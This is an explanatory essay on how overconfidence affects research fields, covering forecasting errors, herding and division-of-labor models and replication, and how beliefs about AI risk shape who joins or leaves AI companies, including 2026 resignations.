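People who promised self-driving cars were wrong in the opposite direction. In 2012, Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In 2016, Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology.

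Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, missed several of his own forecast dates for self-driving cars in a row. In 2016, he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019, he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

All three had products to promote, so they may not have believed their own dates. But researchers with nothing to sell were also too optimistic about driving. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 predicted that AI would be able to drive a truck by 2027, and those surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates.

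Optimists probably did better on mathematics than on driving partly because an AI system has to find a proof only once. If a system finds a correct proof in 1% of attempts, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one, and a computer can check each attempt to identify it. A car that drives safely on 99% of trips would still be far too dangerous to use. A researcher who sees a system work occasionally may therefore have good reason to expect a proof soon, but not a safe car.

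Optimism may hurt people who work on some kinds of long-shot problems but not others. Alignment is probably like driving, since a powerful AI system would have to behave well almost all the time, and nobody has a reliable way to check that it will.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters can also give ranges that are too narrow, whether they expect fast or slow progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* compares forecasts with outcomes for 16 numerical questions on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The middle half of each forecast should contain the outcome 50% of the time, or for about 8 of the 16 questions, but it did so for only 2.

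If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do that badly only about once in 480 tries. The questions probably weren't fully independent, since faster hardware, for example, could affect several answers. Both outcomes inside the range concerned how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which is easier to extrapolate than a technical record.

The evidence that Metaculus forecasters erred in one direction was weaker. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred. The direction of people's errors can change within a few years, so a correction based on the last set of forecasts could make the next set worse.

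The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini designed an exercise that lets people check their own overprecision. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he argued that many people with confident opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong. He also noticed that they tend to make claims too vague for any result to refute, such as that AI will never reason.

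Carlini's questionnaire therefore has about 30 specific questions. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the participant is 90% sure will contain the answer. He offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 with their predictions and how accurate they had been so far.

A well-calibrated person who gives 15 such ranges should miss one or two. If the answers were independent, that person would miss six or more only about once in 440 tries, so one person's answers can reveal severe overprecision. But as with Metaculus, one surprise about the pace of AI could put many answers outside their ranges together. Monthly reminders made no difference to the business owners in Utah, so a yearly email may not change many minds.

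## How overconfident researchers change what a field produces

A researcher who overrates a long shot may waste years on it, but colleagues can still learn from the attempt. Economists and philosophers of science have modeled when such researchers help their field and when they harm it.

### Herds and the people who ignore them

People who copy one another can all be wrong even when they collectively have enough information to be right. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the standard model, in which people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private signal about which option is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

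Suppose each researcher in a field has a signal about whether approach A or B is better, and each signal is right 60% of the time. The first two researchers choose A because their signals favor it. The third has a signal for B but also chooses A, because two signals for A outweigh one for B. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have chosen A with either signal. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and chooses A too, as does everyone after that.

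A herd like this starts once one side leads by two signals, and the chance that it has picked the wrong side is

0.4² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 31%

If 101 people had each followed their own signal instead, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) uses this problem to explain why overconfidence persists. Overconfident people trust their own signals too much and ignore the herd, so their choices reveal information that others can use. They also make more mistakes. In the example, someone who joins a new herd is right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who sticks to their own signal. In the model, overconfident people therefore die out faster than others, but groups can benefit from having some of them.

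### How much overconfidence helps

A very small amount of overconfidence can help the group without hurting the individual. In the example, a second researcher whose signal conflicts with the first one's choice has evenly balanced evidence. The herd is wrong 31% of the time if people in this position follow their own signal. If they toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume, it is wrong 37% of the time, because some of them copy the first choice by chance. Someone who thinks their own signal is slightly better than other people's will follow it. They lose nothing by doing so, since both options look equally good on the evidence, and later researchers learn what their signal was.

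Greater overconfidence delays the herd for longer. The table shows what happens if everyone overrates their own signal but judges other people's correctly.

| How often people think their own signal is right | Lead that starts a herd | Chance the herd is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct), with coin tosses for ties | 2 | 37% |
| Slightly more than 60% | 2 | 31% |
| 75% | 3 | 23% |
| 90% | 6 | 8% |
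| 100% | No herd forms | – |

The more accurate herds take longer to form. When people think their signals are right 90% of the time, about 25 people choose before a herd starts, compared with about four in the second row. Many of those 25 would have done better by copying earlier choices, so a group of ten would gain little from this much overconfidence. When people are certain of their signals, 40% of them choose wrongly, no matter how many people chose before them.

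Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, using a more general model in which a few people have very strong signals. If people slightly underrate one another's information, the group soon settles on the right answer. If they underrate it badly, the group never settles, and if they overrate it, the group may settle permanently on the wrong answer.

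Newcomers who ignore everyone else are worth less to a crowded field than to a new one, because a large group needs only a small share of such people. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) calculates how often people should follow only their own signals for the group's error rate to fall as fast as possible in the long run. When signals are right 60% of the time, the paper's formula has roughly the first 99 people do so. The probability then falls to about 10% for the 1,000th person and about 1% for the 10,000th.

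These models assume that people can see only what others chose. Researchers also publish their results, and if everyone could see every signal, the group would eventually find the right answer without any overconfident members. But in research, nobody gets results from an approach unless somebody tries it, and these models leave that problem out.

### Dividing a field between approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should divide its members between rival methods. He imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. They all use the one they agree is more promising, though the community might do better if some of them tried the other.

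For example, suppose there are 20 researchers, and the chance that a method works with n people on it is

p × (1 − e^(−0.1n))

where e is about 2.718 and p is the chance of success with unlimited people. Let p be 60% for the first method and 30% for the second, and assume that at most one of them can work. Each extra person adds less than the last, so it eventually makes sense to put people on the weaker method.

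| How the researchers choose | First method | Second method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 52% |
| Everyone seeks credit | 18 | 2 | 56% |
| Best division for the community | 13 | 7 | 59% |
| Most people overrate the second method | 5 | 15 | 47% |

The second row assumes that everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of getting the credit. Two people then choose the weaker method because they have fewer rivals there, even though they judge its prospects correctly. According to *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, Kitcher concluded that scientists who want fame may produce better science than those who want only the truth.

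Science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and almost none to anyone close behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens argued that this rule can encourage researchers to spread out across research programs in a way that benefits society.

Both arguments depend on what researchers know. These models assume that researchers know how everyone else is dividing their time and how likely each program is to succeed, but people who take up long shots often know neither. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg's description of his research, reports that he and Muldoon got very different results when they slightly weakened these two key assumptions.

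Overconfident people can also fill the gap, since someone who wrongly thinks the second method is better will work on it without any reward. Kitcher wrote that "we may be grateful to the stubborn minority" who keep working on problematic ideas. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that continents couldn't move, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory that they do, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley defended the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. He was wrong, but Kitcher thought chemistry was better off because somebody had given the theory every chance to succeed.

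However, nothing ensures that the right number of people are overconfident. In the last row of the table, so many people overrate the second method that the community does worse than if everybody had ignored it.

### Stubborn researchers and shared results

In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of how researchers learn from experiments. In one version, seven researchers choose between a method that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 49.9% of the time. In each round, each researcher makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then shares the results with some or all of the others.

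When researchers shared all their results, an unlucky start for the better method could lead everyone to abandon it, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have brought them back. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two others found the better method more often.

Zollman then gave the researchers much stronger initial beliefs, so changing their minds took far more evidence. Groups that shared everything now did best, because their stubborn members kept both methods in use until the evidence could settle the question. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, some groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A field needs a variety of approaches for a while, but it must also be able to drop the bad ones.

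These researchers are too certain of their beliefs, but they do not necessarily overrate their own method. Their reluctance to switch methods also stops colleagues from abandoning a good approach too early.

Zollman's main example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a doctor named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but Palmer had used a stain that did not show the relevant bacteria well. From 1958, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that bacteria cause most ulcers and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Lykoudis's stubbornness did little for his field because few other researchers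 saw his results.

The benefit of limiting communication is less certain than the benefit of variety. Zollman's two methods were almost equally good, and other modelers have found that limiting communication is usually bad advice. An experiment with people, which Stafford describes in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, offers some support for a compromise. Participants who saw one another's solutions every third round did best. They explored on their own between those rounds but still copied good solutions.

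Stubbornness is one of several ways to keep a variety of approaches going. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things help groups by delaying agreement, including slowness to change behavior, garbled messages and sparse social networks. A funder could also maintain variety by paying some people to work on unpopular approaches.

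Researchers could also each consider several theories instead of defending one. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated researchers who each gave some weight to both phlogiston and oxygen as explanations of burning. When the evidence changed, these researchers were uncertain for a while and then switched to oxygen.

In one simulation, half of the researchers measured gas and half measured changes in mass. The two halves came to favor different theories when they shared only what each theory predicted, but both came to favor the oxygen theory when they also shared how strongly they supported each one. A field may therefore benefit if researchers share how likely they think their approach is to succeed, along with their findings. The simulations don't show that real researchers would work as hard on a theory they doubted.

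### Neural networks and the programs that failed

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s, the best-known case of stubbornness leading to success in AI. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In the 1990s, many other machine learning researchers moved to different methods, such as support vector machines, which had a clearer mathematical basis and often worked as well or better.

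In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to recognize objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Most of the field soon returned to neural networks, and today's leading AI systems use them.

This fits the models well, since a small group kept working on an approach and everyone else adopted it once the evidence was clear. But it does not show that the group was overconfident. They left no dated probability estimates to check, and someone can work on an approach for decades while thinking it will probably fail. They also had some encouragement, since banks were using LeCun's networks to read handwritten checks in the 1990s.

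The researchers who left were not necessarily wrong either. The 2012 network learned from 1.2 million labeled images and ran on graphics chips that were far faster than anything available in the mid-1990s. Someone who predicted in 1995 that neural networks would disappoint for the next ten years would have been largely right.

Other AI researchers were just as persistent but did not succeed. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules that a computer could use, and led it until his death in 2023. His team wrote millions of rules and found some commercial uses for them, but Cyc did not lead to general intelligence. In 1982, the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, a roughly ten-year program to build computers that reasoned by logic. It trained many researchers, but other kinds of computer overtook its machines. The company Numenta,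 founded in 2005, spent years developing AI based on a theory of the brain's neocortex, but its methods did not displace ordinary neural networks.

Judging stubbornness only by its successes is a form of selection neglect. Suppose 100 small groups each pursue an unpopular approach. Each group thinks it has a 50% chance of success, but the true chance is 3%. About three groups succeed, and a historian who interviews only their members will find that they were confident and turned out to be right, even though the rest were just as confident. To find out whether stubbornness improves the odds, the historian would have to compare all 100 groups with similar groups that gave up or changed direction.

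The field could still have gained from the groups' overconfidence, if the three successes were worth more than all 100 attempts cost.

### Confident chief executives and promotional language

*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2011) provides some evidence on whether overconfidence increases innovation, using data on large American companies from 1980 to 1994. It classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options that they could have cashed in at a large profit. Most of an executive's wealth and career already depends on the company, so someone who keeps such options probably expects its shares to do very well.

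Galasso and Simcoe found that companies with overconfident chief executives got more patents, when patents that later patents cited often were given more weight. The pattern also appeared when they compared the same company under different chief executives, and it was stronger in competitive industries.

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) measured chief executives' overconfidence from 1993 to 2003 using their stock options and press descriptions of them. Companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research, got more patents and citations for each dollar they spent on it, and had more volatile share prices. The extra innovation appeared only in industries that were already innovative, so confidence seems to help people take opportunities but not create them.

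Neither study assigned chief executives at random. A board that has promising research under way may look for a confident leader, and an executive may keep stock options because of good news that outsiders haven't heard. Keeping options could also reflect either overoptimism or overprecision, which Herz and colleagues linked to opposite effects on exploration. Highly cited patents don't always earn back what they cost.

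*Overconfident entrepreneurs* (2019) reports preliminary findings that overconfident entrepreneurs invested more in innovation and produced more of it, but were also more likely to borrow from informal lenders, who usually charge much more. The article concludes that their overconfidence added economic value on balance.

Science funders may reward people who sound confident. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed tens of thousands of funded and unfunded grant applications to two American agencies and a Danish foundation. Applications with more promotional language were up to twice as likely to get funding. They also tended to contain more innovative ideas, and those that were funded led to papers with more citations.

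The promotional language therefore had some substance. Applicants with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically, and reviewers may be right to notice. But the citations can't show how good the rejected projects would have been, and enthusiastic writing may attract citations as well as grants. Promotional language also doesn't reveal what applicants believe, since they may call a project groundbreaking to meet what they think reviewers expect.

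If confident wording itself helps win funding, funders will favor both people who overrate their projects and people who are willing to exaggerate. This would make a field look more overconfident than its members were when they joined.

### Long shots and false findings

Failed long shots do more damage if researchers mistake them for successes. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for how often this should happen. It depends on three quantities:

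- R, the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it
- power, the chance that a study detects a true effect
- the threshold, the chance that a study reports an effect when there is none

The share of positive results that are true is

power × R ÷ (power × R + threshold)

Suppose a field tests one true hypothesis for every 50 false ones, with a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 5%. The share is

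0.8 × 0.02 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05) = 24%

A hypothetical field tests 5,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. It gets positive results for 80 of the true hypotheses and 250 of the 5,000 false ones. About three-quarters of its apparent discoveries are therefore false, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

Ioannidis also included bias, by which he meant anything that makes a result positive when it should have been negative, such as trying several analyses and reporting only the best. If this happens to a fifth of the negative results, there are 84 true positives and 1,200 false ones, so only about 7% of positive results are true.

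Researchers who overrate their hypotheses will test more unlikely ones, which lowers R. They may also be quicker to dismiss a disappointing result as a mistake and look for an analysis that gives the answer they expect, which increases bias. And they will trust their positive results too much. Someone who thinks the odds of a hypothesis being true are 1 to 5, when they are 1 to 50, will expect 76% of positive results to be true.

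The damage depends on how easily other people can repeat the work. If another team repeats all 330 positive studies in the unbiased example, with the same power and threshold, 64 true findings and about 12 false ones pass again, raising the share that are true from 24% to 84%. In the biased example, carefully repeating all 1,284 positive studies raises that share only from 7% to 53%. If the second team is as biased as the first, the share rises only to 20%.

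Repeating these studies takes few resources compared with doing all 5,100, but researchers are rewarded less for it than for announcing a discovery. The formula applies best to fields that test many separate hypotheses with statistics. It is less relevant to building a machine that does every job or proving a theorem, because success there isn't judged by a 5% significance threshold.

### When claims are cheap to check

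Overconfidence should do less harm where claims are easy to check, because others can then ignore the failures and keep the successes, however confident the original researchers were.

The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 is close to the ideal case. The conjecture concerned rules that use polynomials to turn one point in space into another. It said that if a rule's derivatives satisfy a certain condition, another set of polynomials can undo the rule. A mathematician can verify a counterexample by checking that its derivatives meet the condition and that it sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to undo. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A thousand overconfident people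 could have proposed false counterexamples without misleading anyone for long.

Claimed proofs are usually harder to check, and an expert can take weeks to find the mistake in a long one. Software has reduced this work for proofs written in a language such as Lean. Nobody could read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer could check them.

Easy checking also helps explain why neural networks won over the field so quickly. Anyone could compare error rates on the same ImageNet photographs, and the new network's lead was too large to dismiss. Cyc had no comparable test of its progress toward common sense, so its supporters could go on believing it was getting closer.

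Researchers have no such test for many ideas about AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and had ten researchers score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

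Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Discussion did not increase overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. It did seem to help when researchers said they were strongly confident in their judgments, with agreement rising from 59% to 68%.

Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the choice 77% of the time in these unusually clear cases. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing.

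Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but a simple model connects them. If one proposal really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability a, independently of each other, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

On this assumption, 77% agreement means that each judge is right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement means about 62%. Because 62% is close to the 60% in the herding example, safety researchers who followed one another's choices of project could easily form a mistaken herd. But judges whose errors are not independent could agree often and still be wrong.

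When good proposals are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can approve mostly bad ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposals are good, and a judge has an 87% chance of being right about each one. The judge will approve about 9 good proposals and 129 bad ones, so only about 6% of the approved proposals are good.

The researchers in the experiment might have agreed more with better material or more time. A commenter on a forum post of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. A proposal is also harder to judge than a finished study, even in mathematics. If Tao had seen only a plan to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, he could not have checked in minutes whether it would work. The contrast between the two fields therefore comes partly from comparing plans in one with results in the other.

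Experts agree more about the tractability of some AI safety problems than others. In *Expert Survey* (2025), experts rated the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security. Sixteen experts largely agreed about the tractability of detecting hidden capabilities in AI systems, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Twelve experts' tractability ratings for building AI systems whose behavior people can verify varied more, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Researchers who overrate their chances in the second area are less likely to hear a clear objection from their colleagues.

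Simulations suggest that copying successful colleagues makes matters worse when quality is hard to judge. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who built theories from data they collected. The scientists could see how well a theory fitted those data, but not how well it described the rest of their simulated world. They consistently overrated their theories, and more so in complicated worlds.

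In simulations, scientists who preferred to copy theories that looked successful dropped bad theories quickly but tried fewer new ones, so they were less likely to find better ones. The gap between how good their theories looked and how good they actually were also grew. None of these scientists had joined the field because they were overconfident, so selection of optimistic people would add to an error they already made.

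Overconfident researchers who fail lose time they could have spent on something else, even when their claims are easy to check. When claims are hard to check, their mistakes can also harm other people. A mathematician who publishes a bad counterexample mostly harms their own reputation. But if a researcher wrongly concludes that a safety method works, a company might rely on it in a powerful AI system before anyone finds the mistake.

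## Beliefs about AI risk and who joins or leaves AI companies

People who work in AI disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be manageable has little reason not to build it, while someone who thinks it could kill everyone has a strong reason to work on preventing that. People who build AI might therefore underrate the danger, and people who work on safety might overrate it, even if both have seen the same evidence.

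### Sorting in both directions

In a hypothetical group of 900 researchers who know the same facts about AI, a third put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, a third at 10% and a third at 40%. The table shows what kind of work they choose.

| Estimate of catastrophe | Build AI | Work on safety | Do something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 3 | 147 |
| 10% | 90 | 15 | 195 |
| 40% | 30 | 60 | 210 |
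| Average estimate | 8% | 33% | 19% |

The average estimate across all 900 people is 17%, but the safety researchers' average is four times the builders', even though nobody in the example changed their mind after taking a job. A journalist who interviewed only one of these groups would get a figure that depended heavily on how people choose their work, so either group's estimate is weak evidence on its own.

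Beliefs about rival companies also affect who joins. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a careless company builds advanced AI first and 15% if a careful one does. That person may join the careful company to reduce the risk, even though the project frightens them. Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

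These people may still be overconfident, but about their employer rather than the technology. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy AI morally. These claims can't all be true, but Van den Steen's model suggests how the companies could all sincerely believe them, since people who join the company they trust most will tend to overrate it.

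### When one mistaken group is enough

If any one company can cause a disaster, the most optimistic company matters more than the average one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if they all care only about the common good.

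For example, suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to run a dangerous AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them runs it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If each company has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to run a system, and the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one runs it is 27% with three companies, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. If the companies mostly hire people who think AI is manageable, and this doubles each company's error rate to 20%, the chance with ten companies rises to 89%.

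The calculation assumes that the system really is dangerous, that one company can do the damage alone, and that every company acts on its own judgment. Its least realistic assumption is that the companies' errors are independent, because companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance that at least one runs the system would be only 10%. In an intermediate case, there might be a 5% chance that a flawed safety test fools every company, with independent errors making up the rest of each company's 10%. The chance would then be about 45%. But when the shared test fails, all ten companies go ahead, leaving none to object.

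Companies can lower the risk of a disaster by sharing their judgments about whether to go ahead. If their errors are independent and a company may go ahead only when at least one other agrees, the chance of a disaster falls from 65% to 26%. If at least two others must agree, it falls to 7%.

A company can also learn from the others' refusals. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each company judges it correctly 90% of the time. If a company thinks the system is safe and then hears that two others think it is dangerous, it should lower its confidence that the system is safe from 90% to 10%. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

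An article on the EA Forum suggests that groups facing the unilateralist's curse could deliberate together, decide jointly or adopt a norm of deferring to one another. But these remedies can also block good ideas. If a system is safe and each of ten companies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, a rule requiring all ten to judge it safe would stop it 65% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their proposal to conform. Science has often gained from people who ignored the majority, such as the geologists who kept arguing that continents move. Those geologists could do little harm by being wrong, though, and the case for conforming is stronger when a mistake can't be undone.

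Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves out competition. A company that fears losing to a rival might run a system it suspects is dangerous, so the chance of a company running a dangerous system could be higher than one calculated from honest mistakes alone.

### Who expects a catastrophe

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. This gap could arise because people who worry more about AI are more likely to become experts in it, or because expertise raises their estimates. The two groups have been similarly accurate on the tournament's other questions so far, which doesn't favor either explanation.

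Who signed up for the tournament probably affected the results too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have long treated extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, so the experts' answers may partly reflect the movement's views.

However, AI researchers in general are not obviously less worried. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. This figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 3%, because the survey question had no deadline and covered outcomes other than extinction.

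The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it with an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the institute brought these people together for their disagreement, the gap doesn't show how far apart specialists and superforecasters usually are.

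The discussions are better evidence about the cause of the disagreement. Neither group moved much toward the other. The two groups also looked for questions answerable by 2030 that might change people's minds, but one of the best would be expected to close the gap by only about 1 of its 20 percentage points. If the concerned group had simply known something the skeptics didn't, explaining it should have brought them closer. Different starting beliefs fit the result better, though people may also resist changing their minds in front of opponents.

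The groups were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. These effects included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Many of the skeptics evidently thought that AI could do severe harm, but not so soon or so completely.

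### Thought and worry

Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher odds to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may have convinced them that the danger is real, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

People who study AI risk closely could give much higher estimates of it than others do just because worried people are more likely to study it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the risk at 15% and 800 put it at 3%. Half of the worried researchers study the subject closely, but only a tenth of the others do. The average estimate is then 9.7% among the 180 who study it and 4.5% among everyone else, even though studying it changed nobody's estimate. People who study the subject and decide there is little to fear may also stop reading about it, which would widen the gap.

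Bengio's history is an example of the opposite effect, in which people's work makes them less worried. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says he changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. His account may not be exact, because he is recalling past beliefs in a letter meant to persuade others to do as he did. Still, if such reasoning is common, people who build AI will underrate its dangers even if they had no unusual views when they started.

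Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, seems to have become interested in AI risk early. According to Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before language models made money. That makes it less likely that he adopted his views to suit an employer. But a survey that asked alignment researchers only about their present beliefs would find many of them worried, whether their worry led them to the work or resulted from it.

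To separate the two, researchers could give a random half of a group several hours of reading on AI risk, with arguments from both sides, and compare the two halves' risk estimates a few months later. They would need to pay participants to finish the reading, because otherwise the worried ones might be more likely to continue.

### The departures of 2026

Departures can also change the mix of beliefs among an AI company's staff, because those who leave may not share the views of those who stay. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model. He wrote in his statement that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and that people building it feared in private that it could kill everyone by 2030.

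Coxon left Anthropic two months before he could have kept any of his shares in it, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He therefore had little to gain from making Anthropic's products seem powerful, which some skeptics think is why AI companies talk about extinction. He did still have shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but feared that it would come under pressure to do so. His resignation is thus better evidence of what he expected than of anything Anthropic had done.

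Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Hubinger replied publicly on his own account. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low.

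Hubinger's estimate doesn't show what most people at Anthropic think, because employees who agree with a colleague's alarming post have more reason to reply than those who think the risk is tiny. TechSpot reports that Coxon also said senior staff were more worried than others. They may know more, but they may also have joined when AI safety attracted mostly people who were already worried about AI risk.

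David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* in early October. He argued that the company's culture was broken and that AI companies were not being careful enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

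Robinson's main objection was to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then fixing them. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. His disagreement with OpenAI may therefore be more about whether the company can recover from a failure than about how likely one is.

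Robinson also said that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Most of its staff must therefore have joined after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when OpenAI was already famous. In a company growing this fast, hiring can change the mix of beliefs more than resignations do.

For example, a company might have 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are worried and put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, while the other 800 put it at 5%. The average is 9%. If 30% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave in a year, the average falls to 8.3%. If the company then grows to 2,000 people and only a tenth of the new employees are worried, the average falls further, to 7.5%. If a fifth of them are worried, as in the original staff, it rises from 8.3% to 8.7%. A few resignations could still matter a lot if the people who leave write the safety reports or can delay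 a launch.

Resignations are also an incomplete guide to who is worried. Some people delay leaving until they can keep their shares, some leave without explaining why, and others stay despite their fears. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even though they thought it might spiral out of control.

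### Whether worried staff should leave

On 8 October, Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. The obvious objection is that this would leave those companies to people who worry less about safety. Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in August, wrote that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

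Bengio accepts that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also argues that the companies' leaders have warned about the risks for years without doing enough about them, and that no company or country is ready to build such AI safely.

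Much of the disagreement is about whether cautious employees can change what a company does. Benton believes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Replacing a cautious employee with a less cautious one does little harm if that pressure decides almost everything, but it could do a great deal of harm if individual judgment often decides whether a launch goes ahead.

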